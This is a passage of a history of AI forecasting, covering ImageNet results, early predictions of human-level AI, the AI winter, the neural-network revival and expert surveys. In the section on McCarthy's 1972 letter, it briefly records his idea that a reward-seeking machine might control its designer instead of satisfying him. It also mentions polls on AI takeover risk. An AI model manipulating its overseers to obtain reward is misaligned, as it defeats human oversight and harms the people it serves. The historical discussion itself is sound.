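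The early speech networks replaced only the part of existing recognisers that scored how well a sound fit the words. Companies could keep the rest of the statistical system, so the change was fairly easy to try, and they could see at once whether their error rates fell.

### The ImageNet contest

Vision had a similar test by 2010. ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs that paid online workers sorted into more than 20,000 categories. Its organisers based a yearly contest on 1,000 of them. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that the organisers modelled the contest on an earlier one, which had only 20 categories and about 20,000 images in 2010.

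Every team received about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training and a separate set of unlabelled test photographs. Each program made up to five guesses for every test photograph, and an error meant that all of them were wrong. Five guesses are fairer than one because a photograph labelled "dog" may also show a ball. Random guessing would have been wrong 99.5 percent of the time. Teams sent their guesses to the organisers' server and learned the results when the contest closed.

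The winning error rates fell as follows. The figures after 2014 come from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts the error rate of a trained person at about 5 percent.

| Year | Winner | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners, hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox, hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, neural network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, neural networks | 11.7% |
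| 2014 | GoogLeNet, neural network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet, neural network | 3.6% |
| 2017 | SENet, neural network | 2.3% |

AlexNet's error rate is often given as 15.3 percent, which is correct for a version trained on extra photographs from ImageNet. With the supplied data alone, its error rate was 16.4 percent. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2 percent, so AlexNet led by 9.8 percentage points. The next three teams were within 3.4 points of the runner-up. With at least 100,000 test photographs, chance would typically change a score by only about 0.1 points, so it could not explain AlexNet's lead.

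The older methods had also stopped improving. The best of them had an error rate of 25.8 percent in 2011 and 26.2 percent in 2012. The comparison is slightly rough because the organisers changed some of the categories, but a vision researcher in 2012 had little reason to expect another year of refining hand-designed features to close the ten-point gap.

AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. Its 1.2 million training photographs were not really enough for a network with 60 million weights. Choosing one of 1,000 categories conveys about 10 bits of information, so all the labels together came to about 12 million bits. A network that large can simply memorise its examples. The team reduced this risk by training on shifted and mirrored versions of each photograph and by randomly switching off units during training.

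Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton also wrote in the paper that all their experiments suggested the results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics chips] and bigger datasets". This forecast held up well, although later winners also had better designs. By 2017 the error rate was so low that the organisers retired the classification contest.

### Why scores persuaded people

In 1969 Minsky and Block could draw opposite conclusions from the same theorem about parity because they had never agreed which tasks mattered. Teams in the ImageNet contest, however, accepted the task, the data and the scoring before they knew who would win, so nobody could later attribute AlexNet's win to easier pictures.

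This is a problem for Olazaran's view that technical superiority can never explain how a scientific dispute ends. Two sides that agree on a test in advance have settled much of what superiority means. They can still disagree about whether the test matters, and the reviewers who wanted insight into vision might have said that a low error rate gave them none. But a laboratory with an error rate of 27 percent had a strong practical reason to try the method that had reached 16 percent, especially since Krizhevsky's team had published its code.

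ARPA's two attempts at speech recognition allow a closer comparison than most historical cases. Several of the same laboratories took part in both. The first attempt, in the 1970s, ended in a quarrel because nobody had fully worked out the tests beforehand. When ARPA returned to speech in 1984, its managers and researchers agreed on the evaluation methods in advance. The yearly tests also attracted groups from outside the programme, such as AT&T and Cambridge University. According to the National Academies, every participant quickly adopted the most successful techniques. But computers were also much faster by the 1980s and statistical recognisers had improved, so the tests were only part of the reason the second attempt went better.

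Fields with shared tests tended to change first. Speech researchers had yearly evaluations from the 1980s, and parsing researchers could soon score their programs against sentences that people had analysed. Cyc had no comparable rival and no common test, so its supporters could keep attributing its failures to missing knowledge.

But the tests may not be the main cause of this pattern. Tests and learning programs both need many examples with known answers. AlexNet was trained on ImageNet data, and its results on the ImageNet test drew attention to it. Where correct answers were hard to define or collect, as in common-sense reasoning, it was harder both to compare methods and to train a network. So some fields may have changed first because learning worked there first.

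Tests can also reinforce a mistaken consensus. One standard set of photographs from the 2000s had 101 categories, commonly with 15 to 30 training images each, or about 3,000 in total at most. A network with 60 million weights would have had little chance of doing well if trained on those images alone. Someone who followed the scores closely in 2005 would therefore have had more reason to dismiss neural networks than someone who ignored the scores. The National Academies raise a related worry that ARPA's speech evaluations may have narrowed the range of approaches researchers tried. A shared test is good at showing which method works best with current data and computers, but forecasters need to know which will work best with future ones.

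### Converts and newcomers

The ImageNet results can also help show whether experts changed their minds or newcomers outnumbered them. Five teams lost to AlexNet in 2012, and three of their institutions competed again the following year. Oxford's group switched to deep networks and cut its error rate from 27.0 to 15.2 percent, then to 7.3 percent in 2014. Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman were on its team in 2012 and 2013, so these two experts had changed their method. Amsterdam's group went from 29.6 to 14.3 percent and also used a convolutional network in another part of the 2013 contest.

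Newcomers still accounted for most of the change. By my count from the lists in Russakovsky and colleagues, only four of the 24 teams in 2013 came from institutions that had competed in 2012, and one of those was Toronto, AlexNet's university. The vast majority of the 2013 entries used deep networks, and that would have been true even if Oxford, Amsterdam and Tokyo had all refused to switch.

Vision researchers probably converted more easily than symbolic researchers did. They already trained programs on data, and they had to give up only their hand-designed features. Someone whose career was in logic would have had to start again with different mathematics.

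Symbolic AI researchers and neural-network researchers mostly stayed apart. By the 2010s the neural-network researchers' own conference, now called NeurIPS, was much larger than the meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), where symbolic AI had long been dominant. Neural-network specialists felt more comfortable at other conferences, and after the AI winter many preferred to call their work machine learning. This helps to explain why Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference in 2011, a year before AlexNet, found so few machine-learning specialists willing to join its programme committee.

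Established AI professors do not seem to have left the field in large numbers during the AI winter. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that he has seen no evidence that they did. If they mostly carried on with their own work while machine learning grew, the apparent consensus could have reversed with few of them changing their minds. Agreement on symbolic AI had grown partly because people who worked on networks stopped being counted as AI researchers, and it would have shrunk as soon as people started calling machine learning AI.

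Researchers still move between such communities. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) examined language research from 2010 to 2026 and found authors moving from the language conferences to general machine-learning ones. Polling only the language conferences would therefore give a changing sample of language researchers.

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. It compared the small research areas where they had worked with similar areas whose leading scientists had survived.

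After a star scientist died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, while papers by other scientists rose by 8.6 percent. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so in an area with 100 papers a year, their output would fall from 11 to about 9, while everyone else's would rise from 89 to about 97. The new papers came mainly from people in other fields, drew on different earlier research, and were unusually likely to be highly cited. These outsiders had apparently stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the star, not because the star controlled grants or journals. However, fewer outsiders seemed to enter areas where the star's collaborators held influential positions.

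The result fits AI in some ways. Minsky, Newell, Simon and McCarthy had great authority, their students held many of the important posts, and the successful new methods came largely from outside. But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to sciences with a different structure. They also studied ordinary progress within a settled framework, whereas AI changed its framework. They note that researchers have found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept such changes.

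The dates don't fit Planck's account very well either. All four founders were alive when statistics entered language research in the late 1980s, and only Newell had died by the time Bell Labs' digit readers went into commercial machines. Minsky lived until 2016, more than three years after AlexNet's win. The researchers who replaced symbolic AI did not have to wait for its founders to die, because they had already built up their own conferences and laboratories.

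## How well did early experts forecast the arrival of human-level AI?

A few famous researchers in symbolic AI promised human-level machines within about twenty years, but most of their colleagues seem to have expected a much longer wait. Popular histories tend to mock the field's leaders for their dates as well as their method, and the usual story is that AI experts have been promising human-level machines within twenty years ever since.

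### Simon, Good and Minsky in the original

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. He gave no date for this, but he predicted that within ten years a computer would write music that critics valued and a computer would become world chess champion, which took forty years.

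Simon's most quoted forecast, made in 1960, was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and face-to-face service.

But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better. Suppose that, for the same cost, a machine does ten times as much bookkeeping as a person and twice as much digging. If machines are scarce, employers do best to use them for bookkeeping and leave the digging to people, even though machines are better at both. Simon's qualification was therefore about what employers would do, not what machines could do. His other forecast that year, about machines replacing people throughout organisations, suggests that he meant the technical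 claim literally. He was roughly right that people would still be driving diggers in 1980, but wrong about the reason.

The British mathematician I. J. Good was more careful but no more accurate. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. The estimate assumed that someone would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He predicted that once a machine was good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" would follow and people would no longer need to work.

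In 1962 Good predicted that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with the potential of a human baby to cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton to cost only slightly more than that, and people could then educate it. By 1970 he expected a machine that far surpassed everyone at every intellectual activity in about 1994, give or take ten years. His predicted date had moved back sixteen years in eight years. Even 2004, the latest year in his ranges, was too early.

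Minsky was more cautious at first. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime, which ended in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, when AI was in a slump.

An even bolder forecast often attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in Life magazine as expecting, in three to eight years, a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal (Muehlhauser could not find a copy), and later called the quotation "made up".

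Minsky had an obvious reason to disown the remark, but other evidence supports him. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said Darrach described demonstrations of the robot Shakey that he had never seen, and many of the direct quotations were imaginary or taken out of context. The article also misspells Shakey's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky's other recollection is less convincing. He said he had believed at the time that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years, which is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 1967.

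### What their colleagues expected

These forecasts are a poor guide to what the field believed. Most early AI publications gave no date for human-level AI, and researchers who expected it soon had more reason to write about it than those who expected a long wait.

Some prominent people were openly doubtful. Licklider, who later ran ARPA's computing office, wrote in 1960 that people might have 15 years of working closely with computers before machines could do much important thinking alone, but that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". At a 1961 panel, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs, replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

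Claude Shannon made perhaps the best forecast of the period, because it covered both timing and method. He wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. He considered the simulation of nerve nets an important line of research "with a long-range future", but did not expect spectacular results for a decade or two without a breakthrough in understanding the brain. The eventual breakthrough came mostly from outside brain research.

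Michie's 1972 poll is much better evidence of ordinary opinion than any of these remarks. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, found the questionnaire in the archives. Michie had handed it out at a small meeting in Italy in June 1972, and the poll's 67 respondents later received the same one. Respondents estimated, on a scale from five to fifty years, when machines would reach roughly adult human intelligence.

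Later writers disagree about the results, partly because Michie's article shows them only as a graph. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) lists 0 percent for 5 years, 1 percent for 10, 17 percent for 20, 19 percent for 50 and 25 percent for more than 50. Muehlhauser, relying on a table that Firschein and colleagues published in 1973, gives 27 percent for 20 years or less, 32 percent for 20 to 50 years and 42 percent for more than 50.

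Müller and Bostrom's figures add up to 62, so they can't be percentages of everyone who answered. They make sense as numbers of people, since 62 of the 67 could easily have answered the question. Muehlhauser's percentages come out exactly if there were 60 answers:

16/60 = 27%, 19/60 = 32%, 25/60 = 42%

The 19 and the 25 match Müller and Bostrom's list, so the two versions differ only on whether 16 or 18 people chose 20 years or less, which is about the error to expect from reading a graph. Grace's count of 63 respondents is also close. Müller and Bostrom label the numbers as percentages, which would mean that only 44 percent of respondents expected to wait more than 20 years. The numbers are counts of people, so the correct figure is just over 70 percent.

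The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace noted in 2015 that this was further off than the 30 to 40 years typical of later polls, which is surprising for a field with a reputation for wild optimism. But the scale seems to have had no option between 20 and 50, so someone who expected to wait 35 years had to round up or down. Suppose the 19 people who chose 50 really expected anything from 20 to 50 years, spread evenly. Half of the 60 respondents is 30, and 16 had already chosen 20 years or less, so the median falls after 14 of the 19:

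20 + 30 × 14/19 ≈ 42 years

On that reading, the 1972 respondents were about as optimistic as those of the early 2010s. They were certainly less optimistic than Simon, Good or Minsky.

The 1972 guess that human-level AI was 50 years away looks far more accurate than Simon's guess of 20 years or Good's of 16. AI systems in 2022 did not match adults at everything, but they have improved very quickly since then. The 50-year guess was not necessarily well informed, because most people in the field in 1972 probably imagined that human-level AI would be a symbolic program. If so, many of them were fairly close on the date but wrong about how the system would work.

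The poll also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of respondents called it "negligible". Most of the rest called it "substantial" and a few "overwhelming", even though no program at the time could hold a conversation outside a toy world. These words have no fixed probabilities, so the answers are hard to compare with modern estimates of risk. Most respondents also expected success to enhance human intellectual and cultural life, so some probably believed that AI would greatly benefit people and also pose a substantial risk of displacing them.

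### Five years or five hundred

McCarthy seems to have changed his mind about timing more than the other founders did. According to Moravec, he started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In April 1972, with a year of that decade left, McCarthy wrote to Michie that "some fundamental discoveries have yet to be made". He thought researchers had most likely not even identified the fundamental problems, and that solving them might need a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's. He said it might take five years or five hundred.

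Muehlhauser found no evidence of this range before 1977, and guessed that in the early years McCarthy had been about as optimistic as Simon and Minsky. The letter shows that McCarthy had given up on firm dates by 1972, though Muehlhauser may be right about the 1960s. In 1973 McCarthy wrote in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* that nobody understood intelligence well enough to define a programme likely to produce it "in a specific time". He thought the task was about as hard as designing an artificial animal from DNA.

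It is almost impossible for a range of five to 500 years to be wrong, but it can still contain information. Suppose McCarthy considered every doubling of the time equally likely to bring success, so that 5 to 10 years was as likely as 50 to 100. The chance of success within t years is then:

log(t/5) / log(500/5)

This gives a 30 percent chance within 20 years and a 50 percent chance within 50 years. In Michie's poll, 27 percent of respondents chose 20 years or less and 58 percent chose 50 years or less. McCarthy never said how he would spread the probability, but if he would have spread it roughly this way, his 1972 view of timing was close to the average in the field.

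The letter was less accurate about how AI would be built. McCarthy thought AI would most likely come from people who first understood the nature of intelligence and then programmed computers accordingly. He also mentioned systems that improve themselves without people understanding the improvements, but considered the existing attempts "too primitive to be dangerous". Neural networks are much more like these systems than like the programs he favoured. He did notice one danger of such systems, writing that a machine that gets a reward when its designer presses a button may find it easier to control the designer than to satisfy him.

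McCarthy had written the letter to prepare for Michie's meeting, which took place that June at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for ten men to spend five days discussing the social effects of machine intelligence. Nine worked in computing, and the tenth was a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie had invited as a layman. The villa's director thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

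Participants identified dangers including loss of control over systems too complex to understand, new tools for "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence. Yet McCarthy thought it was "too early to speculate", and the group concluded that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. Powell calls this disingenuous, because the group had just spent days speculating. She suspects that threats to funding made them cautious, since Michie knew that Lighthill was about to criticise his laboratory in a report.

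That explanation fits Michie better than McCarthy, who gave an intellectual reason for waiting in his letter. McCarthy argued that by the time people understood AI well enough to build it, they would also know much more about the consequences of different policies, and could ask the AI itself for advice. This assumed that his forecast of how AI would be built was right. If people can build a highly intelligent system without understanding how it works, they may have to decide what to do with it while knowing little about the consequences. McCarthy also thought that AI might be only five years away, which made waiting a strange policy.

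### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions made since the 1950s and found that dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common. This gives some statistical support to the old joke that experts always expect AI in twenty years. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like past predictions that had already failed. The data did not support another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths.

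The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out. The published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model or an argument. Good, Moravec and Rodney Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's background:

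| Forecasters | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working directly on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The joke fits people who had built their careers on general AI much better than it fits other AI researchers, nearly three quarters of whom gave a different date. Armstrong still sees a tendency to favour 10 to 25 years in every group except the last, but each group is small.

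The comparison with failed predictions has a different problem. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that short predictions have more opportunity to fail. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By 2011, three 10-year predictions, two 20-year ones and one 30-year one have failed, although people made all three kinds equally often. Failed predictions should therefore tend to be shorter than predictions in general. If the two look the same, forecasting habits must have changed, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

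AI Impacts found that predictions of human-level AI from before and after 2000 look very similar. But all six public statements from before 1980 predicted it in less than 30 years, the overall median. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only once in 64 times, so the early public forecasters were probably more optimistic than later ones.

The data also give too much weight to public forecasters. Michie's whole poll counts as a single prediction, the same as Darrach's article in Life. The collection contains fewer independent opinions than its size suggests. In a version with 65 individual forecasts, Muehlhauser found that 46 came from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom the transhumanist Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

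Even if experts did always say that human-level AI was twenty years away, they were not necessarily ignoring the evidence. Suppose AI depends on a discovery that has a 3 percent chance of happening in any year. The chance that it has not happened after n years is 0.97ⁿ, which falls below a half after 23 years. A sensible forecaster in 1960 would say "about 23 years", and could reasonably say so again in 1980 if the discovery had still not happened. Fifty years without success would be some reason to doubt the 3 percent estimate, but not a very strong one, since a wait that long would happen 22 percent of the time.

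### The pessimists of 2006

After the early 1970s, most AI researchers stopped giving dates for human-level AI. Muehlhauser knows of only three individual forecasts in the collection published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated trends in computing power, which depended little on how well symbolic programs were doing.

The next good glimpse of opinion comes from a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, fifty years after the original workshop. The audience included many prominent AI researchers, all the surviving participants of the 1956 workshop, a group of graduate students with Pentagon funding, and a few theoreticians. They voted with wireless handsets on when machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", a phrase that echoes the 1955 proposal. Müller and Bostrom obtained the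 results from the organisers:

| Earliest date | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

Only 7 percent of the 123 voters expected such machines within 25 years, so the joke does not describe this audience. The founders had become more cautious too. McCarthy told the conference that the 1956 workshop had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

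The wording probably explains some of the pessimism. Another question asked when people would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought. Of the 89 people who voted, 49 percent said people already did or would within 50 years, and 21 percent said never. Far fewer people ruled this out, even though a machine that simulates human thought would seem to have most of human intelligence. Some voters may have taken "every other aspect" to include emotions or consciousness. The totals differ, so not everyone voted on both questions.

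Forecasts also depend on which experts are asked. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed a different mix of experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of AI that could do most human jobs was 2040. Most of the Dartmouth voters had said human-level AI would not arrive by 2056.

The audience of 2006 was probably too pessimistic, perhaps by decades. Twenty years later, AI systems can do much of what the question covered, although nobody can yet show that a machine will match "every other aspect" of human intelligence before 2056. The founders had inferred too much from early successes with puzzles and games. By 2006, researchers had seen fifty years of disappointments, but many came from symbolic programs and were weak evidence about how fast neural networks would improve.

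## Did experts foresee the AI winter and the return of neural networks?

Forecasts about AI's funding and reputation are easier to judge than forecasts of human-level AI because they usually cover much shorter periods. The most famous is Drew McDermott's warning about the expert-system boom, which opened a panel at the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) reproduces the whole discussion, so readers can compare his worst case with what happened.

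| McDermott's worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Strategic Computing programme collapses as autonomous vehicles "fail to roll" | Mostly true: the vehicle rolled, but badly, and the government dropped it in 1987 |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project goes nowhere, and the Japanese government immediately leaves computing | Half true: the project missed its main goals, but ran until 1992 and had a successor |
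| Every start-up fails | Mostly true of companies that sold expert-system software |
| All the large companies lose interest | Partly true: AI systems were still a $900 million market in 1994 |
| Nobody can get money for AI | Exaggerated: some work, such as speech recognition, went on well |
| Researchers rename their projects | True |

### What collapsed and what survived

ARPA, by then called DARPA, funded Strategic Computing, whose showpiece was an eight-ton vehicle meant to drive itself. *ARPA and SCI*, a review that quotes at length from Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the programme, describes how shadows, patches of new asphalt and sunlight on polished pebbles confused the vehicle's vision system. When engineers fitted a camera that turned with the road, the vehicle veered back and forth until it ran off the road. DARPA gave up on the vehicle at the end of 1987 and later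 moved its computing money to fast numerical machines.

The plans for expert systems failed for a different reason. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA wanted 30,000 rules at 12,000 a second, and assumed that computing power was the main obstacle. But the 475 rules of the medical program MYCIN had taken 20 person-years to produce. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take:

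30,000 × 20/475 ≈ 1,260 person-years

DARPA hoped that better software tools would make expert systems faster to write, but four years into the programme it was about to end its contracts with the two companies building those tools. When the fast computers arrived, nobody had expert systems that could make good use of them.

However, McDermott's worst case was too pessimistic about the programme's results. Strategic Computing produced DART, a planning system that helped organise logistics for the first Gulf War. According to Roland and Shiman, DART saved the Defense Department more than the entire programme had cost.

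The Fifth Generation project was Japan's attempt to build computers that reason by logic. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts its cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. According to Tech Monitor, most of the manufacturers involved built only one-off prototypes. Watkins, in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reprints a New York Times story from June 1992 which reports that the government was offering the software free to anyone, even foreigners, but was already starting another computing project.

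Not everyone considered the project a failure. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, praised its effect on software research and on how governments organise joint projects. He also argued that its planners had no alternative to logic, because neural networks were then "a good seven years away". That is a fair defence against the charge of ignoring neural networks, but statistical methods were another option, and IBM's speech group had been using them since the 1970s.

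### What the panel expected

Most of the six speakers did not see the winter coming, though McDermott's warning is often taken as proof that insiders did. McDermott himself said he thought neither the worst case nor "even a milder version of it" very likely.

Roger Schank, a colleague of McDermott's at Yale, was the exception. He recalled that when a former student asked him whether doomsday was coming, he said yes. He also gave the best account of how it would happen. Large companies were setting up AI groups with people who had read a book or two on the subject. He expected that when these groups disappointed them, the companies' presidents would complain to senior Defense Department officials, and government money would dry up as well.

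He was right about the first step. According to Communications of the ACM, most companies that bought expert-system software struggled to develop the skills to use it, and a shortage of specialists had driven up wages. Relational databases came out of similar laboratories at about the same time, and start-ups sold them in much the same way. But companies could put them to use, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses. So the collapse of expert systems was not simply what happens after any technology boom.

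The other four speakers were calmer:

- Ronald Ohlander, who managed AI funding at DARPA, expected a "shakeout" among companies but thought government funding would continue and probably grow. It did grow, more than doubling by 1988.
- B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink without bursting.
- Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, thought that exaggerated press coverage might be less of a problem than researchers feared.
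- John McDermott, who had designed XCON, thought that disappointed customers would become better informed and keep paying. He expected the list of successful systems to be much longer within a few years.

It is possible to put a rough number on Drew McDermott's forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If "not very likely" meant 20 percent, and a milder version of the scenario did happen, his score is:

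(1 − 0.2)² = 0.64

Someone who knew nothing and said 50 percent would have scored 0.25. McDermott's scenario was still a valuable warning, because it described what to watch for and he urged people to prevent it. But he predicted that it would not happen, although people remember it as his prediction.

### Forecasts for neural networks in the late 1980s

None of the speakers in 1984 mentioned neural networks, although the paper that made backpropagation famous appeared only two years later. The revival surprised even people who followed the research. At an earlier meeting, nobody suggested that connectionism would soon be the main talking point of AI. Papert, who was there, recalled that he knew work on it was growing but would not have believed such a prediction.

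In the summer of 1987, a conference on neural networks in San Diego attracted 2,000 people, and DARPA wanted to know how much of the excitement was justified. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) addressed this question. Bernard Widrow, who had given up on neural networks in the 1960s, directed the five-month study, and its panels heard about 250 presentations, including one from Minsky.

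They found 77 applications, only four of which were in regular use. One judged the risk of loans, one monitored a light-bulb production line and one recognised 100 spoken words. The most successful, which cleaned up signals on long-distance telephone lines, consisted of a single unit.

The study's main text called it "highly unlikely" that neural networks would replace knowledge-based programs and predicted that they would find a niche. But in the foreword, Jasper Lupo, the DARPA official who had commissioned the work, gave his personal view that neural networks would be "the next major advance in computing technology".

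Neither forecast had a date, so which looks better depends on when someone checks. In 2000 neural networks were roughly in the niche, and Lupo would have seemed overenthusiastic. By 2020 he would have seemed far-sighted, although databases, which the panels had also expected to survive, were still widely used.

The panels did give dates for hardware. Simulators of the time could process about 10⁷ connections a second, roughly a hundredth of the study's estimate for a fly. The panels expected new chips to reach about 10¹² within five or six years, or by about 1994. AlexNet gives a sense of what that speed would have meant. Each photograph used about 0.7 billion connections, training takes about three times as much work as simply running the network, and the team made about 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs:

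0.7 × 10⁹ × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁷

This would have taken more than 700 years at the speed of 1988, but less than three days at the speed expected for 1994. Researchers could not buy that speed cheaply until about 2010, and it came from graphics chips made for video games. The study's projections had relied on optical devices, gallium arsenide and other special-purpose chips, most of which never became important for neural networks.

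The expected money did not arrive either. Pennisi's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* reported that the study suggested spending more than $400 million over eight years, but The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* expected DARPA to announce a two-year programme of seed grants. More than 100 companies were working on neural networks, and Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* listed the products they promised, such as face recognition, automatic loan officers and robot control. Nearly all of these products now exist, but most of the 1980s start-ups did not last long enough to sell them.

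### Minsky and Papert's second verdict

Minsky and Papert responded to the revival in 1988 with a new edition of *Perceptrons*. In a new prologue and epilogue, they argued that little of significance had changed since 1969. They worried that methods like backpropagation, which improve a network in small steps, would succeed on toy problems and fail on large ones. They thought the future lay in many small, specialised networks working together, which is how they believed the brain works.

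One of the 1986 demonstrations shows why it was sensible to worry about size. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a network to tell whether a row of six inputs was symmetrical, with its left half mirroring its right. The network learned to give the two inputs in each mirrored pair equal and opposite weights, so that a symmetrical row added up to zero. The magnitudes of the three pairs' weights were in the ratio 1:2:4, which kept the differences in an asymmetrical row from cancelling out too.

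Each further pair would double the largest weight. In a row of 100 inputs, which has 50 pairs, the largest weight would be 2⁴⁹, or more than 500 trillion, times the smallest. No computer of the time could have trained such a network reliably. But the problem arises only because the network had just two hidden units. With two hidden units for each pair, one for each way the pair can differ, all the weights can stay small. A larger network can therefore solve a problem that looks hopeless in a small one.

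The epilogue's pessimism held up for a long time. Bottou (2017), in the *Foreword* to a reissue of the book, writes that neural network research "died again" after the 1980s and came back two decades later under the name deep learning. But researchers eventually got the best results by training single, very large and fairly uniform networks in small steps, which is close to the opposite of what Minsky and Papert recommended.

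### What experts said just after AlexNet

In 2012 and 2013, at a turning point for AI, Müller and Bostrom asked experts when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The table gives the median year for each group.

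| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median of 2040 depends heavily on people committed to building general AI, who supplied 42 percent of the replies. The most-cited authors gave a median of 2050. These two groups differed more about what would follow. The general-AI group's median estimate was a 90 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of HLMI, compared with 50 percent among the most-cited authors. On average, the general-AI group put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 24 percent,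 and the most-cited authors put it at 8 percent.

People who thought the questions were foolish may have declined to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, for one, refused and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to tell whether this was so.

Before asking for dates, they asked which research approaches might contribute the most to HLMI. Respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked. These are ten of the results:

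| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine many mental abilities in one system | 42.0% |
| Algorithms learned from studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |
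| Bayesian networks | 2.6% |

The first group received these questions in November 2012, only weeks after AlexNet's win. Neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets were the three main ingredients of what came next, and they took fourth, fifth and sixth place. If people had ticked them independently, only about 5 percent would have chosen all three:

0.396 × 0.373 × 0.355 ≈ 0.05

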